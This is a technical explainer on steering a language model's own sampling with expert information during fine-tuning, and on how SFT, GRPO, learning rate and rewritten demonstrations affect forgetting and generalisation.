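# Steering a Model's Own Sampling with Expert Information During Fine-Tuning

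## What problem does steering a model's sampling with expert information address?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already been trained on a large body of text. It is usually meant to add a skill, such as balancing chemical equations or solving competition mathematics, while keeping the model's existing skills. The two standard methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by a human expert or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a checker grades them, and training makes the good ones more likely. SFT tends to damage earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning does less damage, but it has no good attempts to reinforce on a problem the model never gets right. Steering the sampling aims to avoid both problems by giving the model expert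 material while it writes its own training text, then applying an ordinary training method.

### How a model assigns probability to a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question $q$ and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. For a trace $x = (x_0, \dots, x_T)$, meaning the full text of one worked answer with its reasoning,

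$$p(x \mid q) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} p(x_t \mid q, x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Sampling a trace means drawing one token at a time from these distributions. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over the traces it may write for a prompt, the model is a *policy*.

A trace's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the trace gets longer. A trace of 500 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about $10^{-23}$, and at 0.8 it is about $10^{-48}$. Researchers therefore usually compare log probabilities, averaged over the length of the trace. A trace can be entirely correct and still be text the model would almost never produce. For example, a mathematician's terse proof may skip steps that the model usually writes out, or open with an idea the model rarely uses.

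### Imitating the expert

SFT starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of questions paired with expert traces. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, write its cross-entropy loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,x)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log p(x \mid q)\right].$$

The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so each token has its own share of the loss. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one at 0.001 adds 6.9. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that the model gave the lowest probability. The signal is dense because every token contributes to it, and it is available however hard the problem is.

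Expert traces are *off-policy* data, meaning text that the model being trained did not generate. Text sampled from that model is *on-policy*. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but they occur in positions that a novice will rarely reach. A language model trained only to continue correct text has the same problem. In use, it must continue its own text, and after an early mistake it faces contexts that its training never covered. This problem is called *exposure bias*.

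Forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through training on a new task, is a separate trouble. To discuss it one needs a measure of how far apart two policies are, and the usual choice is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree, and swapping them can change its value. Suppose an expert always solves a problem by method A, while the model uses A half the time and B the other half. Then KL(expert ‖ model) is log 2, about 0.69, but KL(model ‖ expert) is infinite because the model sometimes writes B and the expert never does. The SFT loss equals KL(expert ‖ model) plus a term that does not depend on the model, so minimising it pulls the model towards the expert's way of writing, however far that is from the model's own.

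### Learning from graded attempts

The reinforcement learning algorithm that recurs in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ traces, or *rollouts*. A checker gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each rollout then gets an *advantage*,

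$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ its standard deviation. The older algorithm PPO needed a second network to estimate how much reward to expect; in GRPO the group mean does that job.

The training step is a policy gradient. In its simplest form it moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla \log p(y_i \mid q),$$

with $y_i$ the $i$-th rollout. A positive advantage makes the whole rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with the same number applied to every token. Practical versions also limit how far one update can shift a probability, and the original version adds a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model.

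The arithmetic for a group of eight shows what happens at the extremes. The figures use the sample standard deviation.

| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.47 | −0.35 | 4.95 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 7.48 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the group mean and the standard deviation is zero. The advantage formula then gives 0/0, which implementations set to zero. Koyluoglu (2026) points out in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that the tokens generated for these eight long answers change no parameter. A KL penalty, in versions that keep one, can still move the parameters, but only back towards the reference model.

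If one of the eight rollouts succeeds, its advantage is +2.47, seven times the size of each failure's, and the next update makes its line of reasoning more likely. That may be too much weight to put on one lucky rollout. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage of a rare success grow as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the success rate, so it has no limit as $p$ approaches zero. Beliaev therefore only subtracts the mean, which gives +0.875 for the success and −0.125 for each failure. If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is still zero.

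### How often every attempt fails

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per rollout, a group of $G$ fails entirely with probability $(1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.1$ and 16 rollouts this is about 0.185, as *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates. At $p = 0.01$ it is 0.85. The complementary quantity is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

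In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) define a *hard problem* as one on which the base model (the model before fine-tuning) has a pass@k of roughly zero even for large $k$. They went up to $k = 128$.

Such failures are common in ordinary training sets. Koyluoglu ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems. It never solved 34.3% of them, and it always solved another 17.1%, which are just as useless for GRPO. Larger groups help, but slowly. When problems were chosen at random, the share of groups with no variation in reward fell from 62% with four rollouts to 31% with 32. Qu and colleagues found that a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, correctly answered fewer than half the problems in the DAPO-MATH-17K dataset, even with 32 tries at each.

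These figures probably overstate the number of truly hard problems. One experiment capped answers at about 4,000 tokens and the other at about 16,000, and Qu and colleagues themselves warn that cutting rollouts short makes problems look harder than they are. Eight tries are also too few to show that a problem is truly hard, since a model with a 5% chance of solving it on each try will fail all eight about two times in three. Even when the problem is solvable, those eight failed rollouts are wasted in training, because GRPO with eight rollouts has nothing else to learn from.

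A common response is to choose problems more carefully. The DAPO method drops groups whose rewards are all the same and samples more until the batch is full. Koyluoglu's method predicts, before generating anything, which problems will give mixed results. This saves computation and can raise accuracy on problems the model can sometimes solve. But no choice of problems creates a gradient where $p = 0$, as Koyluoglu states. Learning from those problems requires changing how the model generates its attempts or where the training text comes from.

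### The dilemma, and two ways out of it

SFT can train a model on an expert's solution to a problem the model has never solved, but it tends to erase the model's other abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better at similar performance on the new task. However, reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed occasionally, and the problems it would learn the most from are often ones it cannot start on.

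One solution is to change the loss to suit the data. LUFFY, the method from *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), adds traces from a stronger model directly to the GRPO group. A reproduction in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) used one such trace and seven rollouts from the model itself. If only the outside trace is correct, the group is in the "1 of 8" row of the table above, and there is a gradient again. However, the policy gradient assumes text from the model's own distribution. LUFFY therefore multiplies the terms for the outside trace by an importance weight, which is the trained model's token probability divided by that of the model that wrote the trace. It also reshapes these weights with another function, which has its own setting to tune.

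The alternative, which this report covers, is to keep the loss unchanged and change the data to suit the learner. For SFT, Karan and colleagues rework each expert trace until it is more probable under the base model and still correct, then train on the result with the cross-entropy loss given above. In reinforcement learning, Qu and colleagues and *Reuse your FLOPs* both have the model continue from part of a correct solution so that some rollouts succeed.

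In each case the expert material is *privileged information*, meaning it is available during training but not when the model is used. Examples include a reference solution, part of one, or a hint.

### Where the idea comes from

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced the term "privileged information" in *A new learning paradigm* (2009); an earlier version of the theory had called it "hidden information". They noted that human teachers give explanations and comparisons along with the right answers, which the standard theory of machine learning did not account for. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) formalizes the problem. Ordinary training data are pairs $(x, y)$ of a description and a label. Adding privileged information $x^*$ makes them triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, but the learner must still produce a rule that uses only $x$. For example, the rule might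 predict the outcome of surgery from what doctors know beforehand. Records of past patients also include complications during and after the operation, which can help in finding the rule even though they are unknown when the prediction is made.

Vapnik and Izmailov show that in an idealised case, where the teacher can tell the learner exactly how far each example departs from the best rule, error bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\ell$ instead of $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ for $\ell$ examples. In their illustration, the learner needs 320 examples instead of 100,000. Real teachers do not know those quantities, so this is an upper limit on how much expert information could help. The theory concerns classifiers and gives no guarantee for a language model that reads a solution in its prompt.

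Concern about whose text or actions a learner trains on originated separately in robotics and control. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied learners that copy an expert's actions step by step. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits. Over $T$ steps on its own, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, because one error can lead to situations the expert never showed it. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

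Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, records the situations it reaches, asks the expert what to do in each, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. In early rounds, when the learner would not reach useful situations by itself, the expert may also act part of the time. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the number of errors then grows roughly in proportion to $T$. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert who can respond to any situation, and a written solution to a mathematics problem covers only the path its author took.

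The closest predecessor of the present methods is *STaR*, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *STaR* had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write a rationale and an answer for each question. It then fine-tuned the original model on the rationales that led to correct answers and repeated the loop with the improved model. Progress eventually stopped because problems the model got wrong supplied no training signal, a limitation that GRPO shares.

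For each question the model had failed, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the correct answer and asked for a rationale leading there. If the new rationale ended in the right answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had produced it unaided. The model therefore drew the rationale $r$ from $p(r \mid x, y)$, which depends on the answer $y$ as well as the question $x$, instead of from $p(r \mid x)$. They described this as off-policy sampling, so even text that the model writes itself can be off-policy if a hint shaped it.

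On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy was 68.8% without the hinted rationales and 72.5% with them. In arithmetic, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. On grade-school word problems, where hints added only 0.5% of the training problems, accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. Simply raising the randomness of the model's sampling to get more varied attempts made the models worse, because more of the correct answers then came with faulty reasoning.

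Even with hints, flawed reasoning could pass STaR's filter, because STaR checked only the final answer and a random guess on a five-choice question is right one time in five. Some of the rationales that passed were circular: the answer must have a certain property, this option has it, so this option is the answer. Zelikman and colleagues wrote that filtering out such reasoning was an open problem.

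## Why would training on text close to the model's own help it generalise and remember?

Hinted rationales, reworked expert traces and rollouts that continue a partial solution all leave much of the writing to the model being trained. Researchers expect this to help the model forget less of what it could already do and carry over what it learns better to other tasks. Several controlled experiments support the expectation about forgetting, but work from 2026 shows that the learning rate can matter just as much.

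### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on four new tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, and they trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model, to pick up a can. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models and were filtered for correctness. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. At similar scores on the new task, GRPO models lost almost no performance on the other tests, while SFT models lost a good deal, most of all after training on mathematics.

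They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was KL(base ‖ tuned), the divergence between the base model and the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. The search took hundreds of runs, so they used a small network and a toy task. Given a handwritten digit, the network had to output any digit of the same parity, so any even digit was correct for a 6. They had also trained it to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on those pictures. A single quadratic curve in the KL divergence fitted the forgetting in both SFT and GRPO runs, with $R^2 = 0.96$. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the KL fit was looser, at 0.71.

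These fits are only correlations. A high learning rate, for example, could raise the KL divergence and separately damage old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues got stronger evidence from a further experiment with the toy network, in which they deliberately changed the labels. Suppose the base network, shown a 6, gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. The nearest distribution that is always correct, called the information projection of the base model onto the correct answers, drops the odd digits and gives each even digit 0.2. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than GRPO did. SFT on arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, forgot more. Both SFT runs used the same loss and network, so the choice among correct labels caused the difference between them. Why a larger shift on the new task should harm old ones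 remains unexplained, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

They also have an argument for why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model. If a model samples answers and discards the wrong ones, the remaining answers follow the always-correct distribution nearest to the model's current one. Each policy-gradient step moves the model towards that distribution. For certain well-behaved families of distributions, they prove that repeating the step leads to the correct policy nearest the starting point. Neural networks generally do not form such a family, so for language models the theorem is only suggestive.

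To test the argument, they ran four training objectives on the chemistry task. SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as training went on, behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learned from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models, behaved like ordinary SFT. Sampling from the current model, rather than learning from mistakes, therefore explains GRPO's advantage on this task.

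### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion from the two directions of the KL divergence. SFT, as already noted, minimises KL(expert ‖ model). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x),$$

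where $p$ is the model in training, $p_0$ the model it started from and $\pi^*(y \mid x) = p_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one and does not depend on $p$. Maximising the left side therefore minimises KL(model ‖ target), and the target is the starting model reweighted by reward.

A small example shows how the two directions differ. Suppose the ideal model devotes 49% of its output to an old skill, 49% to a new one and 2% to nonsense. Here are three imperfect models:

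| Model | Old skill | New skill | Nonsense | KL(target ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both skills loosely | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Has only the old skill | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Old skill intact, new one half learned | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

KL(target ‖ model), the SFT direction, heavily penalises a model for missing something the target does. For the model with only the old skill, the missing skill adds $0.49 \ln(0.49/0.01) = 1.91$ to the divergence, partly offset by the other terms. KL(model ‖ target), the reinforcement learning direction, penalises output that the target would rarely produce, and the loose model's nonsense adds $0.40 \ln(0.40/0.02) = 1.20$. The loose model therefore has a lower divergence than the one-skill model in the SFT direction and a higher one in the reinforcement learning direction. This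 is why the SFT direction is called *mode-covering* and the other *mode-seeking*, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

By this reasoning, reinforcement learning should be the method that loses skills. Chen and colleagues reply that the argument is based on too simple a model. A large model can change one part of its output without changing another, as in the bottom row of the table, which has the lowest divergence in both directions.

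They illustrated this with bell curves on a line. The target had an old peak and a new one, and training ran until the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9. When the model was a single bell curve, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under the SFT direction and 0.70 under the reinforcement learning direction. They then gave the model two bell curves, one of them already near the old peak. The SFT direction lost 0.12 because its data all came from the new peak, so nothing in them kept that curve near the old peak. The reinforcement learning direction moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the old one nearly intact. But when the spare curve started further from the new peak, the model began to forget under the reinforcement learning direction too. The same could happen on hard problems, where the correct answers lie far from what the model usually writes.

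### Which part of reinforcement learning protects old skills

The simulation is only an illustration, and the stronger evidence in *Retaining by Doing* comes from language models. Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following (IFEval), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle. They then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, along with mathematics and two safety benchmarks. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MMLU answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model, it gained 11.1 points on MMLU but lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tests. Training it with GRPO instead raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points, with no average loss on the other tests.

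GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, so the experiments removed the differences one at a time. Without the KL penalty, the trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's group-based advantage, learned less than GRPO but usually forgot roughly as little. That left the source of the training text as the main explanation.

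They next tested how fresh the text has to be by comparing two versions of SFT. One used correct answers that the model had sampled once, before training began. The other sampled new answers at the start of each epoch (a pass through the questions). Resampling matched ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting, but the fixed samples caused severe forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks when trained on its own fixed MMLU answers, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on the larger model's answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found a similar contrast when training a model to give shorter answers. With the same loss function, resampled data preserved accuracy, while a fixed dataset reduced it substantially.

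The result for fixed samples seems to conflict with the toy network result of Shenfeld and colleagues. By their argument, a model's correct answers, sampled once and filtered, come from the correct distribution nearest the model's own. In the toy network, labels from such a distribution caused the least forgetting. The discrepancy is likely due to the number of possible outputs. A few thousand labels can represent a distribution over ten digits, but five sampled answers per question are too few to represent one over long texts. Two epochs at a high learning rate may then push the model towards those particular answers. The same could happen with the method of Karan and colleagues, which also prepares its training text before fine-tuning starts.

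Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across all their models, methods and tasks, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Pooling tasks with very different scales may partly explain the weakness, since the divergences ran into the hundreds on the arithmetic puzzle and stayed below 50 on MMLU. But even within a single task, KL divergence did not track forgetting across their two SFT variants. In a small experiment with another measure of drift, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models that had drifted equally far, one trained by SFT and the other by learning from a teacher's feedback on its own text. The SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%. Distance from the base model is therefore a useful but incomplete predictor of forgetting.

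### Correct answers that also teach a style

Neither KL argument explains how training on a correct answer can make a model wrong about something else. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, explained this using a model simple enough for exact proofs. The model answers a yes-or-no question with one token, and each answer has several equivalent wordings. Each wording has a score that depends linearly on the prompt, and the model outputs the one with the highest score. The teacher is always right but may use some wordings more often than others.

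Suppose there are two wordings for each answer, "Yes" and "Correct", "No" and "Incorrect". The teacher writes "Yes" for 90% of positive answers but uses the two negative wordings equally. Let $\mu$ be the average prompt of the new task. Starting from a model with no preference between wordings, one average SFT step of size $\eta$ changes each wording's weights along $\mu$ by

$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\left(\text{teacher's share} - \tfrac12\right)\mu.$$

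This is $+0.2\eta\mu$ for "Yes", $-0.2\eta\mu$ for "Correct" and zero for both negative wordings. The model is now slightly more likely to answer "Yes" to a prompt that points along $\mu$, and "Correct" to one that points the other way. In both cases a positive wording gains and the negative ones don't, so a borderline question that the model used to answer "No" can flip to a positive answer, even though every demonstration was correct.

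Reinforcement learning rewards "Yes" and "Correct" equally, so it creates no such tilt. Liang and colleagues prove that, over a limited stretch of training, SFT makes errors on both the old and the new task while reinforcement learning makes none. The proof assumes that both methods start from a model that is perfect on the old task, and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. It also assumes a linear model limited to one token, unlike real language models, and its reinforcement learning averages over every possible answer, whereas GRPO samples only a handful. The theorem therefore shows that style alone can cause forgetting, but not how much of the forgetting in real models comes from style.

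*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to an answer for real models. It compared expert text with the model's own samples and found that the expert text contained many tokens where the model was nearly certain of a different token. Skipping these tokens during training almost eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks used.

The gradient formula suggests why such tokens do harm. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a token's score as the model's probability for that token minus the target probability, which is 1 for the expert's token and 0 for all others. Suppose the expert's token has probability 0.001. If the model gives 0.98 to one rival token, the update pushes that token's score down with a gradient of 0.98. If the model spreads its probability over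 hundreds of tokens, the same total push is divided thinly among them.

Skipping tokens is an intervention, so the link to forgetting is causal. But skipping also removes some of the largest updates, and part of the benefit may come simply from making smaller updates. Xie and colleagues point out that a token can be improbable either because the expert phrased something unusually or because the model lacks the knowledge that the training is meant to supply. Giving improbable tokens less weight has the drawback of treating both cases alike.

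### The learning rate as a rival explanation

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had already found that lowering it greatly reduces the damage from SFT, with comparable performance on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, built on this to challenge the on-policy explanation directly. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' experiments, changing only SFT's learning rate and batch size, the number of examples used for each update. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points.

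| Model and new task | SFT, higher learning rate | SFT, lower learning rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The training text was off-policy in both SFT columns, so the change of settings caused the difference between them. SFT forgot no more than GRPO with the 8B model, but GRPO kept an advantage of about three points with the 1B model. Joshi and colleagues chose the SFT settings for good retention and ran GRPO at a single setting, which favours SFT somewhat. The original settings are also in some doubt, because Chen and colleagues' paper lists a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for the 8B model, while their released script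 has $5\times10^{-5}$. Joshi and colleagues used the script's value and saw the same severe forgetting.

Forgetting seems to depend more on the size of each update than on the number of updates. Smaller batches mean more updates in the same number of epochs, and Joshi and colleagues found that, below the point where severe forgetting sets in, they improved learning without adding to the forgetting. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the base model's. Larger steps rotated the representations roughly in proportion to step size but had diminishing returns in reducing the loss, so each unit of improvement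 came with more rotation.

This is all consistent with the link between drift and forgetting, because a lower learning rate is one way to stay near the base model, and training on text the model would plausibly write is another. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) limited drift directly during SFT and kept general performance close to the base model's. But Joshi and colleagues' results refute the stronger claim that only on-policy training can avoid severe forgetting.

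On-policy text still has practical advantages. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own samples while a copy that sees the expert's answer supplies the target probabilities. It worked across a wider range of learning rates than SFT. On bar exam questions, with both methods tuned for learning and retention together, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. The two performed about equally on chemistry and tool use.

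Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate, and found that SFT on the chemistry questions caused substantial forgetting in Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7B model on questions from the same source, with a learning rate and batch size within the range Shenfeld and colleagues had searched, but their model gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. Different demonstrations might explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

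Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found two more influences on forgetting. The first is spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not. The second is *replay*, which mixes text resembling the old training data into the new. A low learning rate also reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more steps, while replay allowed a high rate without the forgetting.

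Replaying a model's own text during training can protect its old skills, even when that text is unrelated to the new task. Marek and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a hardware design language, while penalising any change in its predictions on text it had generated before this training. This almost eliminated forgetting. When they instead replayed another model's pretraining data with ordinary next-token training, the model forgot more than it did with no replay.

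### Carrying over to other tasks

A model can keep all its old abilities and still be unable to apply what it newly learns to other fields. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* trained models on mathematics alone and identified on-policy training as the key to improvement in other fields, whether the training signal was a reward or a supervised loss.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined the role of the training text more closely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning benchmarks. GRPO raised the average score on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they used one correct answer per problem, written either by a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or by the GRPO-trained model. Both sets of answers improved mathematics performance about equally, but those from the GRPO-trained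 model led to better results on the other benchmarks. A mixture with 30% of its answers from the stronger model worked even better, so using only the text closest to the learner was not the best choice.

Some of these differences probably reflect answer format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the model trained on the stronger model's answers scored 1.1%, well below chance. That suggests the grader often could not find an answer in the model's output.

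Even the best mixture initially fell short of GRPO, but GRPO had trained on eight rollouts per problem and SFT on only one answer. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many rollouts as GRPO, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, it generalised as well as GRPO. With 10% of the text from the stronger model, it did better. They attribute the gain to rarer solution methods, which small datasets leave out. Some of the advantage usually credited to reinforcement learning therefore comes from the amount and variety of its text. However, the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because most of the best SFT data came from a model already trained with GRPO.

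## How do rewriting and expert takeover bring demonstrations closer to the model?

Besides lowering the learning rate, developers can limit forgetting by changing the training text while keeping ordinary SFT. One way is rewriting, in which the model restates an expert's answer so that the training text resembles its own. Another is expert takeover, which suits agents that act over many steps and keeps the expert's wording but starts from situations the model itself reached.

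### Restating an answer in one pass

The simplest form of rewriting shows the model a question together with the expert's answer and asks for a new response. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used a short template that presents the expert's answer as a reference and tells the model to write its own response with that guide. For a question $q$, an expert trace $x$ and a rewriting instruction $c$, the base model $p_0$ samples a rewrite

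$$\tilde{x} \sim p_0(\,\cdot \mid q, x, c).$$

SFT then trains the model on $\tilde{x}$, without the expert trace or the instruction in the context. If a program can check the question's final answer, it compares the two versions and keeps the expert's original when they disagree. STaR had already trained models on rationales written with the answer in view, but it did so to improve reasoning, whereas Yang and colleagues wanted to prevent forgetting. They called their method self-distillation, though that term now usually means matching token probabilities, which their method does not do.

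One of their examples asks for three types of machine learning algorithms. The expert's answer names supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning in a single sentence. The rewrite by Llama-2-7b-chat opens with "I can name three types of machine learning algorithms as follows" and continues with a numbered list that defines each type and gives some uses. It keeps the three names but presents them in the form this chat model usually uses. Training on the expert's sentence would also teach the model to stop after one sentence, a habit that could spread to unrelated questions.

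Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat separately on tool calls, grade-school arithmetic and code, then tested each model on all three. The scores are percentages.

| Training data | Tool calls | Arithmetic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Tool calls, original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Tool calls, rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| Arithmetic, original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
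| Arithmetic, rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| Code, original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Code, rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

Rewriting did not lower scores on the new task, apart from a 0.6-point drop on code, and it usually reduced the losses on other tasks. But even with rewritten answers, training on code cut the tool-call score by more than half. Some of the differences are small in absolute terms. The code test, HumanEval, has 164 problems, so the fall from 13.4% to 9.8% is six problems.

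The effects on safety were larger. Before fine-tuning, the model responded safely to 99.8% of a set of harmful requests, and to 88.9% when the researchers appended text designed to defeat its safeguards. The rate with the added text fell to 26.5% after SFT on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers, but only to 72.7% when the Dolly answers were rewritten first. Rewriting gave a higher rate than ordinary SFT on all seven datasets they tried, and also when they repeated the tool-call experiment with Llama 3 8B. They judged safety by searching for keywords in the responses and used a fixed set of attack texts, so these results are weak evidence about more skilful attacks.

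In a further test, they replaced a growing share of the original answers with rewrites. The larger the share, the less the model's parameters changed and the less it forgot, which supports the idea that the rewriting itself was the cause.

### What a rewrite can lose

A model can introduce mistakes even when it is rewriting a correct answer. In another example from Yang and colleagues, the question is how slicing works in Python. The expert stresses that a slice stops just before its end index, but the model's rewrite includes the false claim that `a[1:3:2]` returns the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5. It returns only the element at position 1. Because an open-ended question like this has no final answer for a program to compare, the error can enter the training set, and SFT then trains the model on it as if it were correct.

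Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn about this drift in meaning in *RAFT*. They convert the original and the rewrite into vectors that represent their content, and discard the rewrite if its vector is too far from the original's. A second model then merges each remaining rewrite with the expert's answer. The similarity filter would probably miss the slicing error, since both texts are about the same topic, but merging may restore the original facts. With SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, SFT on merged answers was 0.9 to 1.7 points more accurate than SFT on the originals in all three fields where they compared the two.

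They also tested the one-pass method on three small models and five fields, including law and science, and it made little difference. Ordinary SFT lowered the average score on a general question-answering benchmark by 6.5 to 21 points, depending on the model. One-pass rewriting changed that score by −1.2, −0.7 and +2.1 points relative to SFT, and accuracy in the new fields by 0.6 points at most. Language models helped write the original answers in these datasets, so the answers may already have been closer to what the tested models would write, leaving less for rewriting to change.

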